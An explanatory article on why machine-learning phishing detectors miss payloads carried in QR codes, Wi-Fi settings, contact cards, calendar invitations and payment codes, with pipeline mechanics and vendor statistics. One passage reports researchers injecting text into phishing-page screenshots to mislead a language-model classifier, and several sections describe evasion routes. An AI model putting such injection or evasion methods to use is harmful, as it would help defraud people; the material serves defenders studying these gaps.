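# Phishing that machine-learning detectors do not read: QR codes, Wi-Fi settings, app links and other carriers

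## How phishing detectors work and what they take as input

Phishing is online fraud in which an attacker poses as a person or organisation the victim trusts in order to obtain passwords, card numbers or other personal data, or to get the victim to do something harmful, such as sending money. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, and its *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) gives about 7.6 billion for the second. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Microsoft reports 8.3bn phishing threats as QR codes surge* that 78% of threats in the first quarter were link-based.

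Since links carry so many attacks, most machine-learning detectors score either a web address (a URL) or the page behind it. *QRNet* (Harb, Trad and Chehab, 2026) describes this as the field's traditional focus. Researchers' labels have the same focus. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Purdue University and Amazon, counts a link as phishing if its page impersonates a known brand or aims to collect credentials, or if it redirects deceptively to a site that does either. These criteria all describe a web destination, so they cannot be applied to an email whose harmful content is a phone number or a set of Wi-Fi settings.

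### One email through the pipeline

When an email poses as a notice from a parcel company and links to a page asking for card details, filters first check where it came from. Microsoft's documentation for its email filter, Defender for Office 365, lists blocks on servers and domains with a bad reputation, followed by three standard tests of the sender. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) compares the sending server with a list that the domain's owner publishes. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) verifies a cryptographic signature. DMARC lets the owner require both and checks that their results match.

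An SPF or DKIM pass means only that the domain authorised the mail, so a dishonest sender can still pass. On 1 June 2026 Microsoft observed a campaign that reached more than 67,000 users in under three hours with messages that passed both checks. The messages only asked for a reply and contained no malicious link or attachment, so a link scanner had nothing harmful to find.

Next, a parser searches the email's plain text, HTML and attachments for content that the later stages can score. *AURA* (Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun, 2026) describes a system that finds links by using pattern matching to search the body and some header fields for strings that look like web addresses. The parser then passes on only the list of addresses and the cleaned text of the message.

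Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud (2026), in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*, designed a broader pipeline as a graduation project in Egypt. Their parser also fingerprints attachments and identifies their file types, then lists the scores due from four analysers, one each for links, headers, attachments and text. They fully built the link and text analysers.

The parcel company's link goes to a URL classifier, a model that uses the address to estimate how likely the link is to be phishing. If the address or the message looks suspicious, the pipeline may also visit the page. Microsoft's filter does this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do no damage. The filter also rewrites the links in a message so that a later click goes through Microsoft's servers, which check the link again.

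The visit to a link can fail. Cloudflare (2024), which sells a competing email filter, describes chains of redirects with a CAPTCHA in the middle, and sites that show a harmless page to anyone outside the intended victim's region. Cloudflare has tools for getting past some of these barriers. When they fail, it uses a model that scores the link based on its structure, domain data and past scans. If the visit succeeds, a page classifier scores the retrieved page.

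At the end, the pipeline combines the scores into a verdict. Ismail and colleagues use a "probabilistic OR", which in its basic form is

P = 1 − (1 − p_link)(1 − p_header)(1 − p_text).

For example, if the link scores 0.9 and the other two inputs score 0.1 and 0.3, the combined score is 0.94. If the parser finds no link and the pipeline counts the missing score as zero, the same email scores 0.37.

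### What URL classifiers use

A URL classifier converts an address into a row of numbers, called features, and a model trained on labelled addresses turns that row into a probability of phishing. The first-stage model of Ismail and colleagues uses thirty features and makes no network connection. Twenty-eight describe the address string, such as its length, the number of dots and hyphens, the share of digits, how typical its characters are of popular domains, and how often its ending (.com, for example) belongs to a legitimate site. The other two compare the address with well-known names.

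One of the most heavily used features is Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the characters in a string are. If p is the share of the string that a given character makes up, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over each different character. The entropy of "example.com" is about 3.1 bits per character, and long random strings score higher. Five features, two of them entropies, account for 63% of the decision points in the model's trees. A raw IP address in place of a domain name is a classic warning sign, but checking for it contributed nothing, and the team removed that feature.

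Other classifiers use learned features. Berjawi and colleagues add an embedding to the usual counts. The embedding is a list of 384 numbers that a neural network computes from the full address, so that similar strings get similar lists. Some models also use domain records. The benchmark in *PHISHREV+* (2026) has 11,430 addresses with 87 features each, including the domain's age and registration length as well as features of the address and the page.

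### How to read the scores

Ismail and colleagues tested their best URL model on 44,896 addresses that they had kept out of training. It flagged 24,542 phishing addresses and missed 59. It passed 20,275 legitimate addresses and wrongly flagged 20.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all addresses classified correctly | 44,817 / 44,896 | 99.82% |
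| Precision | Share of flagged addresses that are phishing | 24,542 / 24,562 | 99.92% |
| Recall | Share of phishing addresses that the model flags | 24,542 / 24,601 | 99.76% |
| False-positive rate | Share of legitimate addresses that the model flags | 20 / 20,295 | 0.10% |

Many papers also give F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low.

All of these depend on a threshold, the probability above which the system labels an address as phishing. A higher threshold usually means fewer false alarms and more misses. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the curve in one number. AUC equals the chance that the model scores a random phishing address higher than a random legitimate one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This model's AUC is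 0.999.

Precision also depends on how common phishing is in the test data. Phishing made up 55% of these addresses, while the team estimates its share of real incoming mail at about 1%. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, a set of 100,000 addresses with 1% phishing would contain 1,000 phishing addresses. The model would catch about 998 of them and raise about 98 false alarms, so precision would fall to 91%.

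Weaker models lose much more precision when phishing is rare. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether three general-purpose language models, all now old, could identify phishing from the address alone. In one test set, 10 of 1,000 addresses were phishing. The published averages for Grok 3, the most accurate of the three, work out to nine phishing addresses caught, one missed and 35 false alarms, which gives an accuracy of 96% and a precision of 20%.

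A detector's headline score may not describe the system in use. Ismail and colleagues deployed a different model from the one in the table, with a stricter threshold and an accuracy of 96.6%. The code for the scanner that users see sets that model's score to zero, so only other components determine the verdict.

### What page classifiers use

A page classifier needs the page, so a person or program must open the address first. The simplest kind works on the page's HTML code and counts links, forms and embedded frames. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) describes ready-made phishing sites that show their login form as an image or assemble it with scripts. A scanner that searches their code for suspicious text therefore finds little, but a screenshot still shows the form.

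Other classifiers look for logos. Phishpedia, described in *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, 2026), detects a logo on the page, matches it to a brand, and compares the page's domain with the brand's real domains. It treats a mismatch as phishing. This works only for brands on its reference list. A later system, PhishIntention, also checks whether the page asks for credentials. When Chen and colleagues ran it on links from social media, its precision was 88% but its recall was only 46%.

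Newer systems give the address, the HTML and the screenshot to a large language model together. Chen and colleagues' MemoPhishAgent also lets its language model choose among five tools, which fetch the page's text, inspect a screenshot, examine a single image, search the web or follow links on the page. The system stores past investigations and reuses them for similar cases. In production, it processes about 60,000 high-risk addresses a week.

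The team tested the agent on 2,765 links from five social platforms, 516 of them phishing, and found 91% recall and 93% precision. Recall fell to 73% without the page text, and precision fell to 73% without the full-page screenshot, so the two inputs evidently supply different evidence.

Language models also process the email's text. In AURA, the URL classifier first estimates the probability p that the message is spam, and the system computes the uncertainty as −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If the uncertainty is at least 0.5, which happens when p is between roughly 0.11 and 0.89, DistilBERT, a small language model, also scores the text. The final score in that case is the average of the two models' scores. A message with no links goes straight to DistilBERT.

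Berjawi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.99 for the whole system, 0.95 for the text model alone and 0.55 for the URL model alone. The emails were labelled as spam or legitimate, so these scores don't measure phishing detection alone. On a separate set of phishing and legitimate emails, the scores were 0.95, 0.92 and 0.46 respectively. The URL model's low scores reflect both links it misjudged and emails with no link for it to judge.

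### One address in three forms

A sender can put a web address such as example.com in an email as typed text, as a picture of that text, or as a picture of a QR code, which stores the address as a pattern of dark and light squares.

The payload is the content that acts on the recipient, and in all three cases it is the same address. The carrier is the object that delivers the payload. It is the message text in the first case and an image file in the other two. The encoding is how the carrier represents the payload.

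| Carrier | Encoding | What recovers the address |
|---|---|---|
| Message text | Plain characters | Pattern matching |
| Image | Pictured letters | Text recognition |
| Image | QR code | A QR decoder |

The input form is the kind of data a classifier accepts. A URL classifier takes a string of characters, and a page classifier may take HTML or a screenshot. The extractor is the part of the pipeline that finds payloads and converts them to the input form. An extractor that only matches patterns in text would find example.com in the first email and return nothing for the other two, although a person could reach the same site from all three.

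Coverage is the share of malicious messages from which the extractor produces input that the classifier can score. If the address were a phishing site and an attacker sent one email of each type, this extractor's coverage would be one third. Adding text recognition and a QR decoder would raise coverage, but improving the URL classifier would not.

### Two ways to evade a detector

One way an attacker can get past a detector is to send input that the classifier receives but scores wrongly. Chen and colleagues tested URLTran, a neural network that judges addresses by their characters alone. On a standard benchmark, its recall was 98% and it was more accurate than their own agent. On social-media links, its recall fell to 80%. Many of those links used address shorteners or pages on legitimate hosting platforms, and their characters looked like those of ordinary links.

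Page classifiers built on language models can also fail this way. The same team added text to screenshots of phishing pages to mislead the model, a technique called prompt injection. Recall fell from 80% to 52% for an earlier system that relies on one reading of the screenshot. For MemoPhishAgent, which uses several kinds of evidence, recall fell only from 90% to 88%, but accuracy fell from 96% to 86%.

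In the other kind of evasion, the classifier never receives the input. Cloudflare illustrates this with two phishing emails. In the first, its crawler follows a link through two redirects to a site that tries to install password-recording software. The second has a QR code and no link to crawl, so the checks that caught the first email have no input. Later in the pipeline, a CAPTCHA can keep the page from the page classifier even though the URL classifier has the address.

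More varied training data, or additional evidence about the same link, can help a classifier that scores its input wrongly, but not when the extractor returns nothing. AURA's special route for emails without links partly solves this problem, since the language model can still catch suspicious wording, but the hidden address goes unexamined. A test on a list of URLs will not reveal the problem, because every item on the list is already in the form that the classifier accepts.

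## QR codes: how they store data and why link scanners miss them

A QR code is a square grid of dark and light cells, called modules, that a camera can turn back into text. Masahiro Hara of the Japanese company Denso Wave invented the format in 1994 to label car parts. The current standard, ISO/IEC's *QR code bar code symbology specification* (2024), divides encoding into seven steps. Nayuki's *Creating a QR Code step by step*, an online demonstration, carries out the process on any text a visitor types in, such as the harmless address https://example.com.

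### From an address to a pattern

The encoder first chooses a mode, which determines how characters become bits. Numeric mode stores digits compactly. Alphanumeric mode covers digits, capital letters and a few symbols, kanji mode covers Japanese characters, and byte mode uses eight bits for each ordinary character. The example has lower-case letters, so it needs byte mode.

The QR standard has 40 sizes, called versions. Version 1 has 21 modules on each side and every later version adds four, so version 40 has 177. How much text fits depends on both the version and the level of error correction, which lets a reader recover the text from a damaged code. Higher levels can repair more damage but leave less room for text. The lowest level, L, can repair about 7% of a code, and *QR Code Tutorial* gives 15% for level M, 25% for Q and 30% for H.

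The example takes up 164 bits, slightly more than version 1 can hold at any level. Version 2, with 25 modules on each side, holds 28 bytes (224 bits) of data at level M. *Data Encoding*, a page of the same tutorial, explains that the bits must fill the whole capacity, so the encoder adds an end marker and then fills the remaining space by alternating two fixed padding bytes.

| Part | Content for https://example.com | Bits |
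|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0100, meaning byte mode | 4 |
| Length | 00010011, meaning 19 characters | 8 |
| Data | 19 characters, starting with 01101000 for "h" | 152 |
| End marker | 0000 | 4 |
| Padding | 7 bytes, alternating 11101100 and 00010001 | 56 |
| Total | | 224 |

The encoder uses Reed–Solomon coding to compute 16 more bytes from these 28. A reader can then repair up to eight wrong bytes anywhere in the 44. Larger codes split the data into blocks and interleave them, so that a scratch slightly damages several blocks instead of destroying one.

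Before placing the bytes, the encoder draws the patterns that a QR reader uses to locate the code and its grid. Large squares in three corners mark the code's position and orientation. Two lines of alternating dark and light modules between them mark the grid spacing, and a smaller square near the fourth corner helps correct for distortion. Of the 625 modules in a version 2 code, 359 remain for data, and the 44 bytes occupy 352 of them.

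The encoder starts placing bits in the bottom-right corner. It fills a strip two modules wide, moving upwards and alternating between the right and left columns. At the top it moves one strip to the left and works downwards. It continues like this across the grid, skipping the fixed parts. A 1 becomes a dark module and a 0 a light one, so the four modules in the bottom-right corner hold the mode, 0100, as light, dark, light, light.

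Some data would produce large blank areas, or shapes that a QR reader could mistake for a corner square. To avoid this, the encoder tries eight masks, which are fixed rules for flipping some of the data modules from dark to light or the reverse, for example in a chessboard pattern. It gives each result penalty points, such as 3 for every two-by-two block of one colour and 40 for every shape resembling a corner square. It keeps the mask with the lowest total and records the mask's number and the error-correction level next to the corner squares.

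### The phone determines what the text does

Decoding reverses the process. The reader finds the corner squares, identifies and removes the mask, collects the bits in the same zigzag order, repairs any errors, and uses the mode and length to recover the 19 characters. Decoding doesn't contact a server. Resolving is a separate step, in which a device visits the decoded address and follows any redirects.

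A phone's software works out what a QR code's text is for from the text itself, usually from how it begins. Nothing in the code marks the text as a web address, and its mode specifies only how to decode the characters. If the text begins with "https://", the phone offers to open a browser. Other beginnings lead it to offer to join a Wi-Fi network, save a contact, call a number or make a payment. The result of a scan therefore depends on the phone and its apps as well as on the code.

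### Why a link scanner finds nothing

A QR code in an email is usually part of a picture, either in the message itself or, far more often, in an attachment. The picture file stores colours, so the characters "https://" appear nowhere in it, and an extractor like AURA's finds no address to pass on. Microsoft (2026) says attackers deliberately exploit this limit of text-based scanning.

ESET (2026), a Slovak security company, observes in its *Threat Report H1 2026* that a product may miss a malicious QR code even though it would have blocked the same address in another form. The product may let the email through even if the address is already on its blocklist, so a longer blocklist would not fix this.

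The FBI's *North Korean Kimsuky Actors Leverage Malicious QR Codes in Spearphishing Campaigns* (2026) lists URL inspection, link rewriting and sandboxing as protections that QR codes bypass. A filter that rewrites only links in text does not change the QR code image, so scanning the code leads straight to the attacker's address instead of through the filter's servers.

Recipients also have trouble checking where a QR code leads. On a computer, a careful reader can hover over a link to see its address, but nobody can read a QR code by eye. The phone normally shows the address only after the person has scanned the code. *How QR-code phishing can slip past corporate security measures* (2026), on ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity, adds that these emails often contain little text, so the reader has few spelling mistakes to notice. A classifier that judges the wording also has less text to analyze.

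A filter can close this gap by decoding QR codes. A separate layer of ESET's email scanner looks for them in most file types, decodes them, and passes the addresses to the same engines that check ordinary links.

### From the work computer to the phone

Scanning a QR code on a work computer's screen also moves the employee from that computer to a phone. If the employee had clicked a link instead, it would have opened on the computer, which the employer may monitor closely with security software and inspection of its network traffic. If the phone is a personal one on a mobile connection, the employer may see neither the visit nor the password the employee types in.

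This helps the attacker less if the employer manages the phone and filters its web traffic, because the filter still checks the address. ESET describes the phone only as potentially unmanaged and says it may lack security controls. The two gaps are also independent. An email filter with a QR decoder closes the first, but it has no effect on the fraudulent codes that ESET reports on parking machines, hire bicycles and fake parking tickets, which don't arrive by email.

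The switch to a phone can also help the attacker evade scanners. According to the FBI, the address in the code often leads first to a server that collects details of the visitor, including the operating system, IP address, language region and screen size. The server uses these details to decide who gets the phishing page, which the attackers have designed for a phone. An automated scanner that looks like an office computer might therefore receive something harmless, even if it decoded the QR code correctly.

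The FBI adds that these attacks frequently end with the theft of a session token, a string that a website gives to a browser after a successful sign-in so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. An attacker who copies it can use the account without the password or the second proof of identity, such as a code from an app, that multi-factor authentication requires. Because the real user signed in successfully, there is no alert about a failed attempt. An ordinary phishing link can lead to the same theft, but with a QR code it happens on a device where the employer is less likely to notice it.

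### Kimsuky and other users of the method

The FBI published a notice on 8 January 2026 warning think tanks, universities and other organisations that work on North Korea. It describes four emails that Kimsuky, a North Korean state-sponsored hacking group, sent in 2025.

Three of Kimsuky's QR-code phishing messages date from May 2025. In one, the sender posed as a foreign adviser, asked the leader of a think tank for views on recent events on the Korean Peninsula, and included a QR code for opening a questionnaire. In another, a supposed embassy employee asked a senior fellow about human rights in North Korea and included a code that supposedly opened a secure drive. The third came from a supposed think tank employee, and its code led to a server Kimsuky controlled. In June, the group invited staff of a strategic advisory firm to a conference that did not exist. The code in that invitation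 opened a registration page with a button that led to a fake Google sign-in form.

The conference email shows why decoding a QR code may not be enough. A system that decoded the code and examined only the first page would have found an invitation to register, with no password field. It would have had to press the button to reach the part that stole information.

The notice does not include the number of victims or whether any of the four attempts succeeded, so it shows that a capable group uses QR codes but not how well they work. The group's choice of targets also makes these emails unrepresentative, because each one closely fits the recipient's profession and a single message to one senior fellow will hardly affect a count of millions of emails.

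Criminals use the method on a larger scale. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers automatically generate a PDF for each victim, with a QR code that leads to a fake Microsoft 365 sign-in page. They use stolen passwords to enter victims' mailboxes, set up rules that help them avoid notice, and send phishing emails to the victims' contacts. These emails come from real accounts on authorised domains, so sender checks such as SPF and DKIM offer little protection.

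### When the destination changes after the check

A filter may decode the QR code and visit the address, but the result of that check may soon be out of date. *Phishing on the Edge of the Web and Mobile Using QR Codes*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 threat research team, examines QR code shorteners. These services create a short address, put it in a QR code, and redirect everyone who scans it to a longer address the customer chooses. The customer can later change that destination from a control panel.

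An attacker can change where the short address leads without changing the QR code's pattern of modules or the text it stores. Suppose a filter checks an email at eight in the morning, when the address leads to an ordinary company website, and correctly delivers the message. The attacker changes the destination at nine, and an employee who scans the code at ten reaches a phishing page. For an ordinary link, a check at the moment of clicking is designed to catch this kind of change, but scanning the code with a phone bypasses that check.

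Shorteners also make the decoded address less informative. A character-based URL classifier receives the domain of a legitimate service with many honest customers. Shortened social-media links, which present much the same problem, lowered URLTran's recall. The phone's preview shows the same domain, so a cautious user learns little from it either.

In one of Unit 42's cases, a page on a popular file-sharing site displayed a school's logo and a QR code with a short address. The address led to a CAPTCHA and then to an imitation of the Outlook sign-in page, but a few days later it no longer worked. An investigator who tried it then would have found no phishing page, and a researcher building a test set from old codes would have the same problem.

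Unit 42 saw traffic to well-known QR shorteners grow by 55% from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2024 and by another 44% over the following year, a little more than doubling in total. These figures cover all traffic, most of which may well be legitimate, so they measure how familiar the services have become rather than how often criminals use them. Misuse is uneven across industries, with financial firms accounting for 4.8% of the shortener traffic that Unit 42 observed but 29% of the malicious cases.

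### How much QR phishing there is

Several security companies publish counts of QR phishing, and almost every one counts something different. Microsoft counts email attacks. ESET and Kaspersky (2026) each count emails that their own products detect. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2025) from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, includes a count of unique QR codes by the email-security company Mimecast. Unit 42 looks for QR codes on web pages that its automated crawlers visit.

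| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | QR phishing attacks by email | January, March and June 2026 | 7.6 million, 18.7 million and 8.3 million |
| ESET | Phishing emails with a QR code | December 2025 to May 2026 | About 100,000 a month, 11% of detected phishing emails |
| Kaspersky | Phishing emails with a malicious QR code | August and November 2025 | 46,969 and 249,723 |
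| Mimecast, in APWG's report | Unique malicious QR codes | July to September 2025 | 716,306 |
| Unit 42 | QR codes on crawled web pages | Daily average | About 75,000 a day, 15% malicious |

These numbers count different things, so they cannot be added or ranked. An attacker can send one QR code to a million people, which would add one to a count like Mimecast's and a million to a count of emails. An attacker can also generate a new code for every recipient, as in the campaign Cisco Talos describes, which would raise both counts equally. Unit 42 found one code, for downloading a gambling app, at 10,022 different web addresses.

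Percentages are also hard to compare. Microsoft detected 2.6 billion phishing emails in March 2026, and its 18.7 million QR attacks that month, the peak, were about 0.7% of the total. ESET's share is 11%, about fifteen times as high. The two companies' customers, products and definitions of a phishing email all differ. ESET's figures imply only about 900,000 detected phishing emails a month, possibly because its products often scan mail after another company's filter has removed the more obvious attacks. That would raise the share of attacks that the earlier filter tends to miss. Neither company has tested this explanation, so it would be wrong to quote either percentage as the share of all phishing that uses QR codes.

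ESET defines the first half of 2026 as December 2025 to May 2026. It calls QR phishing in that period a record high, but it has tracked the category separately only since September 2025, so the record is based on nine months of data. ESET's and Microsoft's trends partly agree. ESET's detections rose from the start of 2026 and peaked in April, a month after Microsoft's.

All these counts also leave out the attacks that the companies failed to detect. If 100 QR phishing emails arrive and a scanner decodes and recognises 60, the company reports 60. If a better decoder then catches 90, the reported figure rises by half although the attackers have done nothing new. The count can also fall while the danger grows, if attackers switch to a form that the decoder cannot read. In the terms of the previous section, a published volume is the number of attacks multiplied by the system's coverage and by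 the recall of whatever judges the decoded address, and the companies do not publish these factors separately.

### The fall after March 2026

Microsoft's monthly figures rose by 59% in February and 55% in March, then fell by 7% in April, 38% in May and 22% in June. Microsoft (2026) links the fall to an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that appeared in August 2023 and rents out ready-made phishing sites to other criminals. These sites sit between the victim and the real sign-in page. They pass the password and second proof of identity to the real site, so they can capture the session token it returns.

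In early March 2026, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit disrupted Tycoon2FA's infrastructure with Europol and several companies. Phishing messages leading to the service fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.5 million in May and 1.2 million in June 2026, a 92% drop by June. The operators lost their Cloudflare hosting, which had made their pages harder to scan and take down. By the end of June, no other service had grown to a similar size.

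There is strong evidence that the operation badly damaged Tycoon2FA, but its effect on QR phishing as a whole is less clear because most QR campaigns led to other sites. Tycoon2FA's share of QR campaigns peaked at 33% in November 2025 and had already fallen to 20% in March, before reaching 14% in June. If all campaigns were the same size, Tycoon2FA would account for roughly 3.7 million of March's QR attacks and 1.2 million of June's. That drop of about 2.5 million is only about a quarter of the overall fall of 10.4 million. Campaigns vary in size, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that most of the fall came from attacks that did not lead to Tycoon2FA.

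The timing partly supports the connection. QR phishing fell most steeply in May, when Tycoon2FA's volume dropped by 74%. The operation may also have had indirect effects, such as making customers of similar services more cautious, though Microsoft offers no evidence of that. But QR phishing had more than doubled between January and March, while Tycoon2FA's share was below its November peak. Other groups must therefore have driven much of the rise, and they could have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Microsoft is also judging the results of an operation it led.

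Phishing in general did not decline along with QR phishing. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) counted 425,808 phishing sites in June, the most in any month since April 2023. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the third quarter, published on 5 November, reports that QR phishing declined while email phishing as a whole rose sharply at the end of the quarter.

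## Wi-Fi settings, contacts, phone numbers and payment requests as payloads

Web addresses are the most common payload in QR phishing. *Detecting Quishing Attacks with Machine Learning Techniques Through QR Code Analysis* (Trad and Chehab, 2025) also lists Wi-Fi credentials, contact details, text messages, calendar events and cryptocurrency transactions. In Unit 42's data, about 3% of QR codes open an app or a phone function instead of an ordinary web page. That figure includes harmless codes.

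A URL classifier has nothing meaningful to score in a network name or a phone number, because neither has a domain, a registration date or a web page. A program could still compute the text's length and entropy and return a probability, but the result would be worthless because the model learned how those features relate to phishing from web addresses. Training a new model would require labelled examples, and Trad and Chehab knew of no labelled dataset for payloads other than web addresses.

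Emails give the best estimate of how much phishing works without a link. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from APWG's reporting system, dated June 2025 to June 2026. The language model GPT-5.1 labelled the action each email requested. On a sample of 1,000 emails, its labels closely matched those of two human researchers, with an F1 of 0.99.

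In 73.0% of the emails, the only requested action was to open a link. Another 18.2% asked for a single other action, such as phoning, replying, opening an attachment or sending cryptocurrency. The 18.2% slightly overstates the share that a URL classifier cannot check, since some of the attachments may contain links. A further 4.1% asked for several actions, usually including opening a link, so blocking the link would not stop the other requests. The percentages exclude exact duplicates, so they are shares of distinct emails rather than of all the emails that reach inboxes.

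### What each payload does, and how strong the evidence is

In the table below, "observed" means a source describes real attacks that used the payload. "Demonstrated" means researchers showed the step working, and "described" means they only presented the attack as possible.

| Payload | What it stores | What the phone offers after a scan | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi settings | Network name, encryption type, password | To join the network | Described |
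| Contact card | Name, phone number, email and web addresses | To save the contact | Saving demonstrated, attack described |
| Pre-written message | Recipient, subject, text | To send the message | Described |
| Calendar entry | Title, times, place, description | To add the event | Described in QR codes, observed in emailed files |
| Payment request | Recipient's account or wallet, sometimes an amount | To pay | Observed |
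| Phone number | The number | To call | Described in QR codes, demonstrated in email links, observed in email text and attachments |

Unit 42 says it did not observe some of the scenarios in its table of QR attacks, but the table doesn't mark which ones. The real cases it discusses involve payments, account takeovers and app downloads. None uses Wi-Fi settings, a contact card, a pre-written message or a calendar entry.

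### Joining a network the attacker runs

Cafés and hotels use Wi-Fi QR codes to save guests from typing a password. According to ITEdgeNews' *Malicious QR Codes Hijack Users to Rogue Wi-Fi*, the phone first shows a banner with a prompt to connect, so the victim normally has to agree, although Unit 42's table describes the connection as automatic. The banner gives the user little basis for deciding. The wireless-security company Bastille (2026) points out that an expected network name doesn't establish that the equipment behind it is legitimate.

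Once the phone has joined, its traffic passes through the attacker's equipment. The Wi-Fi password protects only the radio link between the phone and that equipment, so it stops neighbours from reading the traffic but does not stop the attacker. HTTPS protects against the attacker by encrypting traffic between the phone and a website.

If a victim on such a network opens their bank's website, the attacker can direct the phone to a different server, but the browser shows a warning because that server cannot present a valid certificate for the bank's domain. If the attacker lets the real connection through, they can usually see which site the phone contacts, but not the password. ESET warns that interception on these networks exposes unencrypted passwords, card numbers and messages.

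HTTPS doesn't protect a victim who gives information directly to the attacker or installs the attacker's software. Many public networks show a sign-in page, or captive portal, before they let a device online, and whoever controls the network decides what appears there. Malwarebytes' *Travelers targeted when logging into hotel Wi-Fi networks* (2026) describes an attack called CaptiveCrunch, which offered hotel guests a fake Windows network repair tool, browser update or document viewer.

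Malwarebytes recommends using a phone's mobile connection instead of public Wi-Fi, or using a VPN if public Wi-Fi is unavoidable. A VPN encrypts all of a device's traffic as far as a server outside the local network, but the user has to log in through the portal before starting the VPN, so it cannot protect that login. Bastille passes on advice from another security company, ReliaQuest, that employers should use an always-on VPN and look up domain names through their own servers instead of the hotel's.

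CaptiveCrunch shows what a hostile network can do, but the guests were logging in to hotel Wi-Fi and the attack didn't depend on a QR code. There appears to be no documented case of an attacker using a malicious Wi-Fi QR code against real victims. The published material consists of warnings like ITEdgeNews's and the entry in Unit 42's table.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it. Augustyniak and Zwierzykowski, in *Evil Twin Attack in Wi-Fi Networks*, review two decades of rogue networks that impersonate real ones. They argue that these networks are hard to detect and that incident reports systematically underestimate them. A code printed on a café wall would also never pass through an email filter, so the filter could not count it.

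### Contact cards and pre-written messages

Saving a malicious contact card does no harm until the victim opens its web address, or uses its phone number or email address, believing the entry is genuine. Unit 42 shows a sample card beside the contact entry it creates on a phone. The example shows that the phone keeps the web address, but it is not evidence that anyone has fallen for such a card.

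A contact card with a malicious web address in one field is hard to classify. The phone treats the text as a contact, not a URL, but a URL classifier could still score the address inside it. An extractor that accepts decoded text only when all of it is a web address would discard the card. An extractor that searches the text for anything resembling an address, as AURA's does with emails, would find it. The card therefore counts towards coverage only in the second system.

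A contact card with a harmless web address can still contain a malicious phone number or email address, which a URL classifier does not check. A pipeline can reject a card for a malicious web address alone, but it should check the other fields before approving one.

Pre-written messages raise the same problem. A scan opens the phone's email or messaging app with the recipient and text filled in, and the user has to press send. Unit 42 describes messages whose text includes a malicious web address. The recipient may then be the one at risk, since the link comes from someone they know. An extractor could find the address if it searched the whole decoded text. If the text contained no address, only a model that judges wording would have anything to analyze.

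### Calendar entries

Unit 42 describes a calendar entry with a malicious link in the location field, which the victim would open when trying to join the meeting. If the entry comes from a QR code, the victim first has to agree to add it. An emailed invitation usually arrives as an ICS file, a standard format that calendar programs can read, and may be added without the victim's agreement.

According to Rapid7, Outlook and Google Calendar in certain configurations process these files and create tentative events even if the user never opens the email. Barracuda (2026) reports that the event often remains after the email is quarantined or the recipient deletes it. A victim may therefore first notice the attack through a calendar reminder.

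Some of these invitations contain no malicious link. Sublime Security describes an attacker who sent one through FreeConferenceCall, a legitimate conference service. In the message, the attacker told recipients to ignore the conference details and call a different number. The service automatically attached an ICS file with the same text, which put the attacker's instructions in the calendar.

IRONSCALES's *A Fake Bitdefender Charge Showed Up on the Calendar, Not the Inbox* reports a March 2026 case in which a calendar event's description announced a false charge for antivirus software. Every link led to Google's own servers, so link checks had nothing to flag. The attacker had registered a domain for the operation only a day earlier, which a check of domain records might have caught.

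Other invitations lead to a phishing site. *The Rise of Calendar Invite Abuse* (Vekaria and Puttonen, 2026) reports 43,000 emails that abused calendar invitations within a month, and describes a campaign of more than 4,000 emails with QR codes inside the ICS files. Fortra has found a campaign that uses invitations to take over Microsoft accounts.

Microsoft's report on the second quarter of 2026 puts ICS files at roughly 4% of the malicious files it detected in the text, but at 2% in a chart. The chart covers April to June, while the text doesn't state the period for its figure. Microsoft also reports that the volume of malicious ICS files rose by 277% from May to June.

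The figures agree if 4% is the share for June alone. If ICS volume was the same in April and May, and the total number of malicious files was the same in all three months, a quarterly share of 2% works out to about 1% in each of April and May and 3.9% in June. This is an inference, but it would be wrong to present 4% as the quarterly share.

A single large campaign can also change the figures for such a small category. On 14 and 15 June, Microsoft observed one that targeted more than 107,000 users and attached an ICS file to every message. Microsoft gives no count of ICS files, so it isn't clear how much of the rise this campaign explains. A different attachment, a second email saved as a file, led to the malware. *The Silent Invitation* (Jalal and Ravichandhiran, 2026) reports a 49% increase in calendar-invitation phishing over a longer period of six months.

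Park and colleagues found ICS calendar files in 56,831 emails, about 2% of their collection. When a file contained a phone number, the email's text had the same number in 97.8% of cases. A scanner that reads phone numbers in email text would therefore miss few by ignoring the calendar file. The file is useful to the attacker mainly because the event can stay in the calendar after the email is removed, so a defender has to remove both.

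### Payment requests

After scanning a payment code, the victim sees a payment app with the recipient already filled in and has to approve the transfer. Unit 42 found examples on three web pages. One offered easy investment returns for an initial payment in Bitcoin, and another promoted a get-rich-quick scheme with payment through a popular cryptocurrency wallet. The third advertised hackers for hire, with payment through WeChat, though its customers are not typical phishing victims.

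A wallet address looks equally random whether it belongs to a shop or a criminal, so a detector can learn little from its characters. Blocking every payment code isn't practical, since Unit 42 also found legitimate codes for WeChat Pay, Alipay and several cryptocurrencies. But the codes in these scams appeared on web pages, which had their own addresses and text. A page classifier could have analyzed the promise of easy returns even if it could not interpret the code.

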